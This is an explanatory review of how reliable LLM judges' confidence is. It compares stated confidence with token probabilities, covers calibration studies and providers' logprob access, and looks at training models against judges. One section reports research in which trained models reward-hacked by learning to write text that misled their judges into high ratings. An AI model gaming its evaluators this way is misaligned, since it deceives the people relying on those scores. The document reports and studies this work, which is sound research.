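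G-Eval uses token probabilities, but it is still prompted evaluation, because the text being judged is in the prompt and the probabilities are those of the rating. GPTScore, an earlier method, is closer to the probability-based tests in the grammar studies, because it scores a text by how likely the model is to generate it after an instruction. Liu and colleagues compared the two on SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings. The average rank correlation with the experts was 0.417 for GPTScore, 0.401 for G-Eval with GPT-3.5 and 0.514 for G-Eval with GPT-4. Asking for a rating therefore helped only with the stronger model, as in the grammar tests.

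Weighting ratings by token probability added little in GPT-4, whose correlation was 0.502 without it, but raised GPT-3.5's correlation from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4 did not return token probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by sampling 20 ratings per text. Part of the best-known evidence for scores based on token probabilities therefore relies on estimates.

### The older advice

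Until recently, the usual advice was to prefer token probabilities to stated confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises an influential study by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models mostly stated a confidence between 80% and 100%, usually a multiple of 5. Such scores are little help in deciding which answers to distrust. Wang, Zhang and Choi later found that scores computed from the judge's token probabilities outperformed the single rating it writes, whether it graded texts singly, in pairs or in lists.

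There was also a theoretical argument for the advice. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) argues that probabilities give direct access to what the model has learned, while stated confidence depends on the model's ability to report its uncertainty. That argument is strongest for base models, since tuning often makes token probabilities less well calibrated.

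The evidence for the advice was always mixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists three earlier studies that compared the signals. One found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, one found token probabilities better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers beat stated confidence. The paper adds that which signal does better can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are identical. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model can also be well calibrated on one signal and badly calibrated on the other, so good calibration on one is weak evidence of good calibration on the other.

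### A warning and a two-sided argument

Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues that the advice no longer holds for the newest commercial models. The study covers up to 18 models and three sets of judging tasks:

- SummEval has 100 articles with 17 summaries each. The judges decided whether each summary was consistent with the article, coherent and relevant.
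- AggreFact tests whether a source supports a claim. Hsiao used nine of its tasks, with 300 examples each.
- HelpSteer2 has replies to user prompts, each rated by three to five people. Hsiao used 800 of them.

In each call, the judge answers "True" or "False" about one text and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. An answer of "False" with a confidence of 90 amounts to a 10% probability of "True".

The plain prompt explains what each range of confidence means. The full prompt adds the warning "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and tells the judge that it is especially overconfident when it answers "False". It also asks the judge to argue for "True" and then for "False" before deciding.

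Hsiao measured expected calibration error with bins that each hold the same number of judgments. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on AggreFact, the full prompt cut the error from 8.9% to 3.8% in the study's calibration curves, and from 9.1% to 3.3% in its results by model, which the next table uses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported ones.

| Model | Error, plain prompt | Error, with warning | Error, full prompt | Balanced accuracy, plain → full |
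|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% → 80.2% |
| o1 | 11.0% | 7.4% | 5.8% | 80.6% → 79.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 81.7% → 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 81.3% → 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 12.9% | 13.5% | 80.7% → 78.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 82.4% → 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% | 81.3% → 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 80.9% → 82.0% |
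| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 81.5% → 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 83.3% → 83.0% |

Hsiao calls the first five models "pre-2025" and the rest "post-2025", but the dividing line is the middle of 2025, since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in April and June of that year.

The warning accounts for nearly all the improvement in calibration. On its own, it lowered the error in all ten models, by an average of 4.5 points in the older group and 3.6 in the newer one. The two-sided argument alone changed the error by at most 0.2 points on average. In GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the argument to the warning made calibration significantly worse, by about two points.

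A warning like this could overcorrect, since it makes the same claim about every judge on every task. To check, Hsiao scored each of the 90 combinations of model and task separately. The full prompt did better in 67 of them and was not significantly worse in any. But balanced accuracy was close to 80% throughout, so the study does not show how the warning affects a judge that is right 98% of the time and reports matching confidence.

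The full prompt lowered average balanced accuracy by 1.8 points in the older models and raised it by 0.7 points in the newer ones. Hsiao attributes this difference to the newer models' ability to follow a more complicated prompt without judging less accurately. The difference is small, but it appeared again when Hsiao repeated the test with six of the models on a second sample of examples.

The newer models' confidence is not better calibrated, though. With the full prompt, the average calibration error is 6.7% in the older group and 7.9% in the newer one. Within the GPT family, it rises with every release, from 4.1% in GPT-4o to 9.1% in GPT-5.4. A user who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and kept the full prompt would get slightly more accurate verdicts but less reliable confidence scores.

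Hsiao also reports how evenly each judge uses the confidence scale. With the scale cut into ten bins and $q_b$ as the share of judgments in bin *b*, the measure is

$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}} \sum_{b=1}^{10} \sqrt{q_b}$$

Spread is 100% when every bin holds the same share and 32% when one bin holds everything. The full prompt raised it in all ten models, for example from 75.8% to 89.6% in Sonnet 4.5. More spread helps to break ties, but it is not a goal in itself. A perfect judge would give every supported claim a probability of 1 and every unsupported claim 0, so its spread would be at most 45%.

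### Four GPT models

Hsiao could compare stated confidence with token probabilities only in the GPT family, the only family of leading models that still returned token probabilities over several releases. Hsiao tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on SummEval, and computed the rank correlation between each model's scores and the experts' ratings using G-Eval, the plain prompt, the full prompt, and a version with the warning and free-form reasoning.

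The correlations for all three kinds of stated confidence rose steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, while G-Eval's went up and down. Hsiao also measured how much each score's correlation depends on agreement among the experts. They agreed most about consistency (0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), less about coherence (0.55) and least about relevance (0.40). G-Eval was less sensitive to expert agreement than stated confidence in the two older models, but more sensitive in the two newer ones.

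Low sensitivity to expert disagreement is weak evidence that a judge is good. A judge that correlated with the experts at 0.30 on all three qualities would be completely insensitive to their disagreement, but worse on every quality than a judge with correlations of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. The steady rise in the correlations is better evidence for Hsiao's conclusion.

The comparison changes several things at once. In G-Eval, the judge gives a rating from 1 to 5, while under the stated-confidence prompts it gives a yes-or-no verdict and a percentage. The full prompt also contains a warning and requires the judge to write out arguments before deciding. If the full prompt beats G-Eval, the reason could be the arguments rather than the switch from token probabilities to stated confidence.

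The plain prompt partly separates these explanations, because it has no warning and doesn't ask for reasoning. Under this prompt, correlation with the experts also rose across the four models, so newer GPT models seem to state more informative confidence even without a warning or a request for reasoning. But Hsiao's claim that stated confidence has overtaken G-Eval is about the full prompt. The rise under the plain prompt supports only the direction of the trend.

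The two signals may also come from different model settings. Hsiao lists token probabilities in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as available only in some configurations. If those configurations have the models' built-in reasoning turned off, as in the later GPT-6 family, a fair comparison needs stated confidence from the same setting. A cleaner experiment would take both signals from a single reply to the plain prompt, reading the probability of the token "True" or "False" and then the number the judge writes after it. Any remaining difference would then come from the signals themselves.

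Hsiao also could not compute a calibration error for the expected ratings, because a rating of 3.4 is not a probability of being right. On the four GPT models, stated confidence ranks summaries more as experts do. Hsiao studied only judges that grade one text at a time, so the older finding that token probabilities help in pairwise and listwise judging remains untested on the newer models.

### Round numbers in newer models

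Newer models still tend to state their confidence in round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer exam questions, mathematics problems and questions that invite common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings.

| Model | Favourite number | Share of replies | Accuracy when giving it | Calibration error |
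|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 0.15 |

Almost all of Gemini's calibration error comes from replies that give a confidence of 100. These make up 68.4% of its replies and overstate its accuracy by 21 points, which contributes 0.684 × 0.21 = 0.14 to an error of 0.15. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had the largest error of the newer models in Hsiao's results, and the warning in the prompt reduced it by only about one point.

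The clustering harms the ranking of answers less than it harms calibration. AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.88 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Gemini, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A user can therefore use the stated confidences to pick out the least reliable answers, but shouldn't read "95" as a 95% chance of being right.

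All the models separated their right answers from their wrong ones slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on the usual scale from 0 to 100. On Dai and Wang's measure of efficiency, where 1 means that the stated confidence loses no available information, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.79. These small gains need some caution because the measure's numerator and denominator both come from the same confidence numbers, cut at different thresholds. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 left the models' stated confidence bunched near the top, and the models still preferred round numbers on scales with odd limits such as 0 to 73. The details of the request matter for judges as well. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) tests several, including whether to ask how confident the judge is or how likely its answer is to be correct.

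Stated confidence is much less useful in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their next-token probabilities, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. This matches the grammar results, where probabilities worked better for small models and prompts worked better for large ones. The older advice therefore still applies to anyone using a small open model as a cheap judge.

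### What the stated number adds

If a model produced its stated confidence directly from its token probabilities, the number would be at most a rounded copy of them. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether this happens in Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal states they could inspect and alter. The model answered trivia questions, then saw each question with its answer and chose a confidence class without writing any reasoning.

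Six measures based on the log probability of the answer together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal state at the line break right after the answer explained 38%. Most of the information about stated confidence in that state is therefore missing from the token probabilities.

To find out whether the model uses that state, Kumaran and colleagues copied it from one question to another. Copying it from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence lowered the model's reported confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect. Altering the state just before the answer, which determines the answer's first token, did not change stated confidence. The model seems to evaluate an answer as soon as the answer is complete, before anyone asks for a confidence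 rating, and to retrieve that evaluation later. They found the evaluation in the same location in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion.

Information that is absent from the token probabilities could still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Hsiao cites this study as a reason to expect more from stated confidence, but in this test the log probability of the answer, averaged over its tokens, separated right from wrong answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71 for stated confidence. The model is also smaller and older than the ones in Hsiao's newer group.

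Stated confidence and token probabilities seem to complement each other, since their correlation was only about 0.3. If both are roughly normally distributed among right answers and among wrong answers, combining them would give an AUROC of about 0.79, better than either alone. Their low agreement helps here, as it does when a tester looks for errors in minimal pairs.

This may not carry over to judges, because Gemma was rating its own short answers, while a judge usually rates a long text that another model wrote. The evaluation that forms after an answer might depend on the model having produced that answer, although Kumaran and colleagues did feed the answer back in the prompt. Stated confidence may also not reflect some of what a model represents about its own accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the internal signals for calibration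 and for stated confidence point in unrelated directions.

### Who still returns token probabilities

A user can combine stated confidence with token probabilities only if the provider supplies both, and fewer providers do so each year. The table draws on Hsiao's survey of commercial interfaces and the providers' own pages.

| Provider | Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, for the 20 likeliest tokens |
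| OpenAI | o1, GPT-5 | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In some configurations, for 5 tokens |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning turned off |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, for 20 tokens |
| Google | Gemini 3.x | No |
| Anthropic | All Claude models | No |

The GPT-6 rows follow from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow that setting. Users of the other three models must choose between a judge that reasons and one that returns token probabilities.

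Google withdrew token probabilities from its 3.x Gemini models within about a year of announcing the feature. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced in July 2025 that Google's cloud platform would return token probabilities for Gemini. A developer's post, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, describes how the feature worked on previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until it started returning an error. Another developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and the reply was that the change is intentional and covers all 3.x models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese page on its interface for code written for OpenAI's models, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty.

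Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token probability, and some hosting services also return probabilities. Databricks, for example, has a setting that returns up to 20 alternatives for each token the model writes, according to Microsoft's reference. The probabilities from such a service cover only the model's own output. That is enough for G-Eval, but GPTScore and minimal-pair tests need the probability of a text that the tester supplies.

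The cut from 20 alternatives to 5 in the GPT models also affects G-Eval. Five ratings would just fit, but the most likely tokens may include the same digit with a leading space, or a formatting mark, and push an unlikely rating off the list. If a rating of 5 had a true probability of 2% and was left out, a score near 3 would fall by about 0.04. That would rarely matter except in near-ties, which the expected rating is supposed to separate.

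When token probabilities are unavailable, a user can estimate them from repeated samples, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4. For the two summaries with expected ratings of 3.10 and 3.38, a single sampled rating has a standard deviation of a little over 0.8, so the average of 20 samples has a standard error of about 0.19. At 20 samples per summary, the two would be in the wrong order about one time in seven. Halving the error takes 80 calls per summary, while stated confidence needs only the one call that produces the verdict.

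## Judges that reason first and judges trained to be calibrated

A judge that reasons before it answers needs repeated sampling even when its token probabilities are available, because the probability of the verdict token depends on the reasoning in each sample.

### Averaging over reasoning chains

Such a judge writes a chain of reasoning *z* about the item *x* and then gives its verdict. The probability of "Yes" at the verdict position holds only for that chain. The judge's overall probability of "Yes" is the average over all the chains it might have written, which a tester can estimate from *K* sampled ones:

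$$P(\text{Yes} \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(\text{Yes} \mid x, z) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} P(\text{Yes} \mid x, z_i)$$

Suppose a tester samples ten chains. After seven of them, the probability of "Yes" is 0.99, and after the other three it is 0.01. The average is (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01)/10, or about 0.70. A tester who reads the verdict token after a single chain would see either 0.99 or 0.01, far from that average. The standard error of the average is about 0.14 with ten chains and 0.08 with 32.

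Probabilities this extreme are normal after reasoning. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, measured the verdict token's probability in 279 replies from a judge that reasons first. The median was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. On 150 claims whose evidence points both ways, four judges in the same study returned a one-sided verdict 21% to 48% of the time, although the prompt offered "conflicting" as an answer. A token probability that is always close to 1 cannot separate those mistakes from the correct verdicts. Asking again in a fresh conversation worked better, as two of the judges then recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong this way.

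*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reproduced the effect in models that read images. The researchers had a model answer 200 problems, then reason further and answer again with its earlier reply still in its context. The model was somewhat uncertain in its first answers, but after one more round of reasoning, the probability of its answer was close to 1.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured how reasoning changes a judge's ratings. With ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's rating probabilities was 0.103 when it answered directly and 0.039 when it first wrote a short explanation. After an explanation, the expected rating therefore carries little more information than the most likely rating. On a set of human preferences, Llama-3.1-8B's expected ratings identified the better reply 79.3% of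 the time without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Small models did need the explanation, however, when they had to choose directly between two replies.

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to check mathematics solutions. Because a single chain of reasoning may contain a mistake, they averaged the probability of "Yes" over 32 chains. For one wrong solution, a conventional reward model gave a score of 0.827, while the average was 0.438.

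An average of this kind measures how consistently the judge reaches a verdict. If all ten chains repeat the same mistake, the average is 0.99 even though the verdict is wrong. A user may also want to know how much confidence a particular chain justifies. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates the uncertainty about a question before any reasoning from the uncertainty that remains once a particular chain exists, and *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state a separate confidence for each. A chain that finds a real arithmetic error justifies more confidence than one that finds nothing, and averaging over chains hides that difference.

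### Training models against reasoning judges

Developers also use judges to supply the reward in preference training, where a judge's mistakes affect the model being trained. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason are better for this purpose. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the reference and treated its 0-to-9 ratings as correct. They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce about 164,000 of those ratings. The non-reasoning judges learned to write the rating directly. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reference's reasoning, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded ratings close to the reference's.

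Each finished judge then supplied the reward for training models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reward was the expected rating computed from token probabilities, as in G-Eval. The reference judge graded the trained models on 1,000 new prompts. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the reference | Reference's ratings during training |
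|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with written criteria | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 0.893 | Kept rising |

By the end of training, nearly all the models received close to the maximum reward from their own judge. With the first three judges, the reference's ratings fell as the reward rose, which researchers call reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall.

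A judge's agreement with the reference did not predict how well it worked for training. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the reference less than the 14-billion-parameter judges did, but only the model trained against the smaller judge kept improving when scored by the reference. One likely reason is that agreement was measured on replies from ordinary models, while reinforcement learning pushes a model toward replies unlike any in that test.

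The rising ratings were misleading too. Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to write text that misled its judge into giving high ratings. The same text misled the reference, even after the researchers rewrote the judging prompt to prevent it. It also misled GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, where the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The reasoning judges seem to have copied the reference closely enough to share its weaknesses. That would explain why imitation mattered, since training against the judge that learned to reason without it led to ordinary reward hacking.

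The study shows that a graded reward from token probabilities did not protect the non-reasoning judges. It provides less evidence about reasoning judges' probabilities, because an expected rating computed after a reasoning chain will usually sit close to a whole number. Averaging over chains might help, but it would take a lot of compute. The 8-billion-parameter judge's agreement rose from 0.799 with 43-token chains to 0.893 with 982-token chains, so averaging 32 long chains would take about 31,000 tokens per reply.

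### Self-evaluation in base models

If the trouble with token probabilities comes from tuning, developers could try to repair them with further training. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, argue that this needs very little data because base models can already judge their own work. They asked base models to predict the ratings that GPT-5.4 would give their answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, each from 0 to 9. Their measure of success is

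$$c = \left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the average distance in points between the predicted and actual ratings. They call *c* calibration, although it measures closeness to the judge and not the match between confidence and accuracy.

With a few examples in the prompt and no training, the base version of Qwen3-4B reached 0.63 on HelpSteer2, an error of about 1.8 points per rating. The judge's rating was among the model's five most likely digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that the ability is largely present before training.

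Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. GPT-5.4 gave mostly middling ratings, so a model that always predicted a typical rating would score well without evaluating the answer. The paper's breakdown suggests that this partly explains the base model's performance, since its predictions were best for middling answers and worse for very good and very bad ones.

The training method repeats four steps:

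1. The model answers a prompt and adds its five predicted ratings, and GPT-5.4 rates the same answer.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the model with 0.7 times the answer's quality plus 0.3 times *c*. Quality is the average of the first three ratings, divided by 9. A reply without readable ratings earns −1.
3. The researchers replace the predicted ratings in the saved replies with GPT-5.4's and train the model on those rating tokens alone, so this step leaves the answers out of the training loss. They sample low, middling and high ratings about equally often.
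4. The cycle starts again, 15 times in all, with the same 160 prompts.

The third step acts directly on the token probabilities because it uses the next-token objective of pretraining, which a model can minimize only by giving each digit the probability that the judge would choose it. The baseline, which the researchers adapted from a method called RLCR, uses only the first two steps, but with about 5,000 prompts.

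| Model and test | Judge | Base | Baseline | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer2 | GPT-5.4 | 0.632 | 0.675 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3-4B, WildBench | GPT-5.4 | 0.504 | 0.541 | 0.609 |
| Qwen3-4B, HelpSteer2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.585 | 0.621 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | GPT-5.4 | 0.501 | 0.597 | 0.749 |

The answers also improved, from 0.644 to 0.704 for Qwen on HelpSteer2. The third row shows that the model learned more than GPT-5.4's habits, because Claude played no part in the training. Still, every judge in the study is a language model, and each result comes from one training run.

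The method needed more training than the figure of 160 prompts suggests, because the model wrote new answers to those prompts in every cycle and GPT-5.4 rated them. It reached the baseline's final scores with 31 times fewer distinct prompts, or about 12 times fewer if every use of a prompt is counted. The Llama result doesn't fit well with the claim that the ability was present before training. Llama started well below Qwen and finished above it, so the score before training was a poor guide to what training could produce.

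### A judge that returns probabilities

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) describes a judge that returns a probability for each of a fixed list of answers and writes no text. Agnihotri and Kapoor's company, FuturixAI, built this judge by adding a trained output layer to Qwen3.8-27B. Such models are called typed decision models. Using this one as a reward takes three stages.

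First, the model reads a problem and a response and receives the question of whether the final answer is correct, with the options "correct" and "incorrect". It answers in both option orders, and the researchers average the two probabilities to cancel any preference for a position. They then adjust the averaged probability *p* with a formula that has two fitted numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$\ln \frac{r}{1-r} = a \ln \frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

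They fitted *a* and *b* on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept both values fixed. Finally, they trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using 100 steps of reinforcement learning with *r* as the reward.

The most useful baseline is the unmodified Qwen3.8-27B with the same prompt and adjustment, scored by the probabilities of its answer letters. For the decision model, the fitted *a* was 1.04 and *b* was −0.56, which turns a raw probability of 0.95 into 0.92. For the answer letters, *a* was 0.72 and *b* was −0.80, which turns 0.95 into 0.79. An *a* below 1 pulls probabilities toward the middle, as a higher temperature does, so only the answer-letter probabilities needed correction for sharpening.

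The next table gives accuracy on 500 held-out problems after training and the reward's calibration error on the answers the small model wrote during training.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Answer letters | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Decision model | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | – |

The decision model trained the small model as well as the answer key did, without access to the answers, but its better calibration may not be the reason. Its lead of 1.3 points over the answer letters has a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which of the two trains better. The lead is small because their training method compares eight answers to the same problem and subtracts their average reward. A judge that scores all eight answers 0.1 too low therefore gives the same training signal as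 it would without that error. Only score differences within a group affect training, and in 57% of the groups the eight answers were all right or all wrong. Calibration matters more when a user compares scores across different problems or decides which verdicts to trust.

The calibration also did not carry over to every kind of problem. On problems that the small model mostly fails, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. On code, answers with a raw probability above 0.9 were right 74% of the time. Refitting *a* and *b* on 100 labelled code answers lowered the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

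Agnihotri and Kapoor found no sign of reward hacking, but they stopped after 100 steps. In Liu and colleagues' study, the models that learned to mislead their judges began to gain quickly only after 700 to 1,000 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor's results also come from one training run, one small model and one subject, and they were testing their own company's judge.

### Two opening tokens

An experiment on reasoning suggests that a base model can have much of an ability without showing it in its answers. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's reply and let it write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, the two tokens were a full stop with two line breaks, followed by "Okay". Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. For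 Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

The researchers found these openings without using any correct answers. For each model, they listed the 20 openings it was most likely to produce on 30 training problems, sampled 16 replies per problem for each opening, and kept the opening whose replies agreed most often on the final answer.

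An opening *c* and the rest of the reply *y* have the joint probability

$$P(c, y \mid x) = P(c \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, c)$$

so reinforcement learning could improve a model by making good openings more likely or by improving what follows them. It did mostly the former. The trained and untrained models' next-token probabilities differed most in the first two positions and were similar after that. In Olmo, training raised the probability of the opening from 0.14 to 0.65.

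The effect comes from the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's late pretraining data. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and repeated this stage of training, the model solved 37.2% of the problems when its reply opened with "Chicken", compared with 2.4% without the edit. A base model's hidden reasoning ability may therefore come from examples of reasoning that its developers put in the training data.

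None of the openings the researchers tried worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and they compared base models only with versions trained with reinforcement learning and no instruction tuning. The result also concerns solving problems and may not hold for judging.

For judging, the evidence is mixed. When Liu and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen3-14B criteria written by the reference judge, its agreement with the reference rose from 0.417 to 0.609 with no change to its weights. Fine-tuning on the reference's ratings brought agreement to 0.878. The additional gain from fine-tuning may reflect skill, or just familiarity with how the reference uses its scale.

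Agnihotri and Kapoor ran a control that better separates the two possibilities. They trained a new output layer on the unchanged internal states of Qwen3.8-27B, using the same labels as for their decision model. They measured the Brier score, the average squared distance between a probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The answer letters scored 0.217, the new layer on unchanged states 0.198, and a new layer on the decision model's states 0.177. Almost half of the improvement therefore came from reading the existing states better, and the rest required changing them, so the extra training seems to have built part of the ability and made the other part usable.

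### Training for accuracy and training for calibration

The training objective affects a judge's probabilities even when it does not affect its verdicts. Suppose a judge cannot tell apart the answers in some group, and "Yes" is right for 60% of them. If training gives a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.4 for "No". In the ideal result of preference training, that difference adds 0.2/β to the log odds of "Yes". If β is 0.05 and the judge starts with a 60% probability of "Yes", the log odds rise from 0.4 to 4.4 and the probability rises to 0.99, although the judge is still right only 60% of the time.

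A Brier penalty works differently. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability *q* and "Yes" is right with probability *p*, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

Suppose a judge reports probability *q* for a statement that is true with probability *p*. The derivative of its expected squared-error penalty with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), so the penalty is lowest when *q* equals *p*. At *p* = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for a judge that reports 0.6 and 0.39 for one that reports 0.99. Scoring rules whose expected penalty is lowest at the true probability are called proper, and the logarithmic loss used in pretraining is one of them. However, pretraining applies this loss to predictions of which text comes next, and that text is not always true.

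*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) explains that the developers of typed decision models make calibration an explicit goal. Laya learns from a reward built on proper scoring rules, and TypeSafe's Jev goes through a reinforcement learning stage for calibration. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses Jev's probabilities to accept its confident verdicts and pass the uncertain ones to a stronger judge. Jev was right on 99.8% of the items that 13 other judges all got right. Its disadvantage was concentrated on items of medium difficulty.

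An independent test shows that aiming for good calibration does not guarantee it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight typed decision models with seven ordinary judge models. The decision models' calibration errors ranged from 0.07 to 0.25. Each was biased in at least three of twelve tests, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. All eight changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places, which the 2026 judge models hardly did.

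Well-calibrated judges still showed these biases, because calibration error is an average over ordinary prompts and does not predict how an irrelevant cue will change a verdict. The probabilities were useful, though, because in most tests the cues mainly reversed verdicts that the model had been unsure about. A user who sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge would therefore also catch many of the biased ones. A typed decision model costs about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judge models, so the user could easily afford the second judgment.
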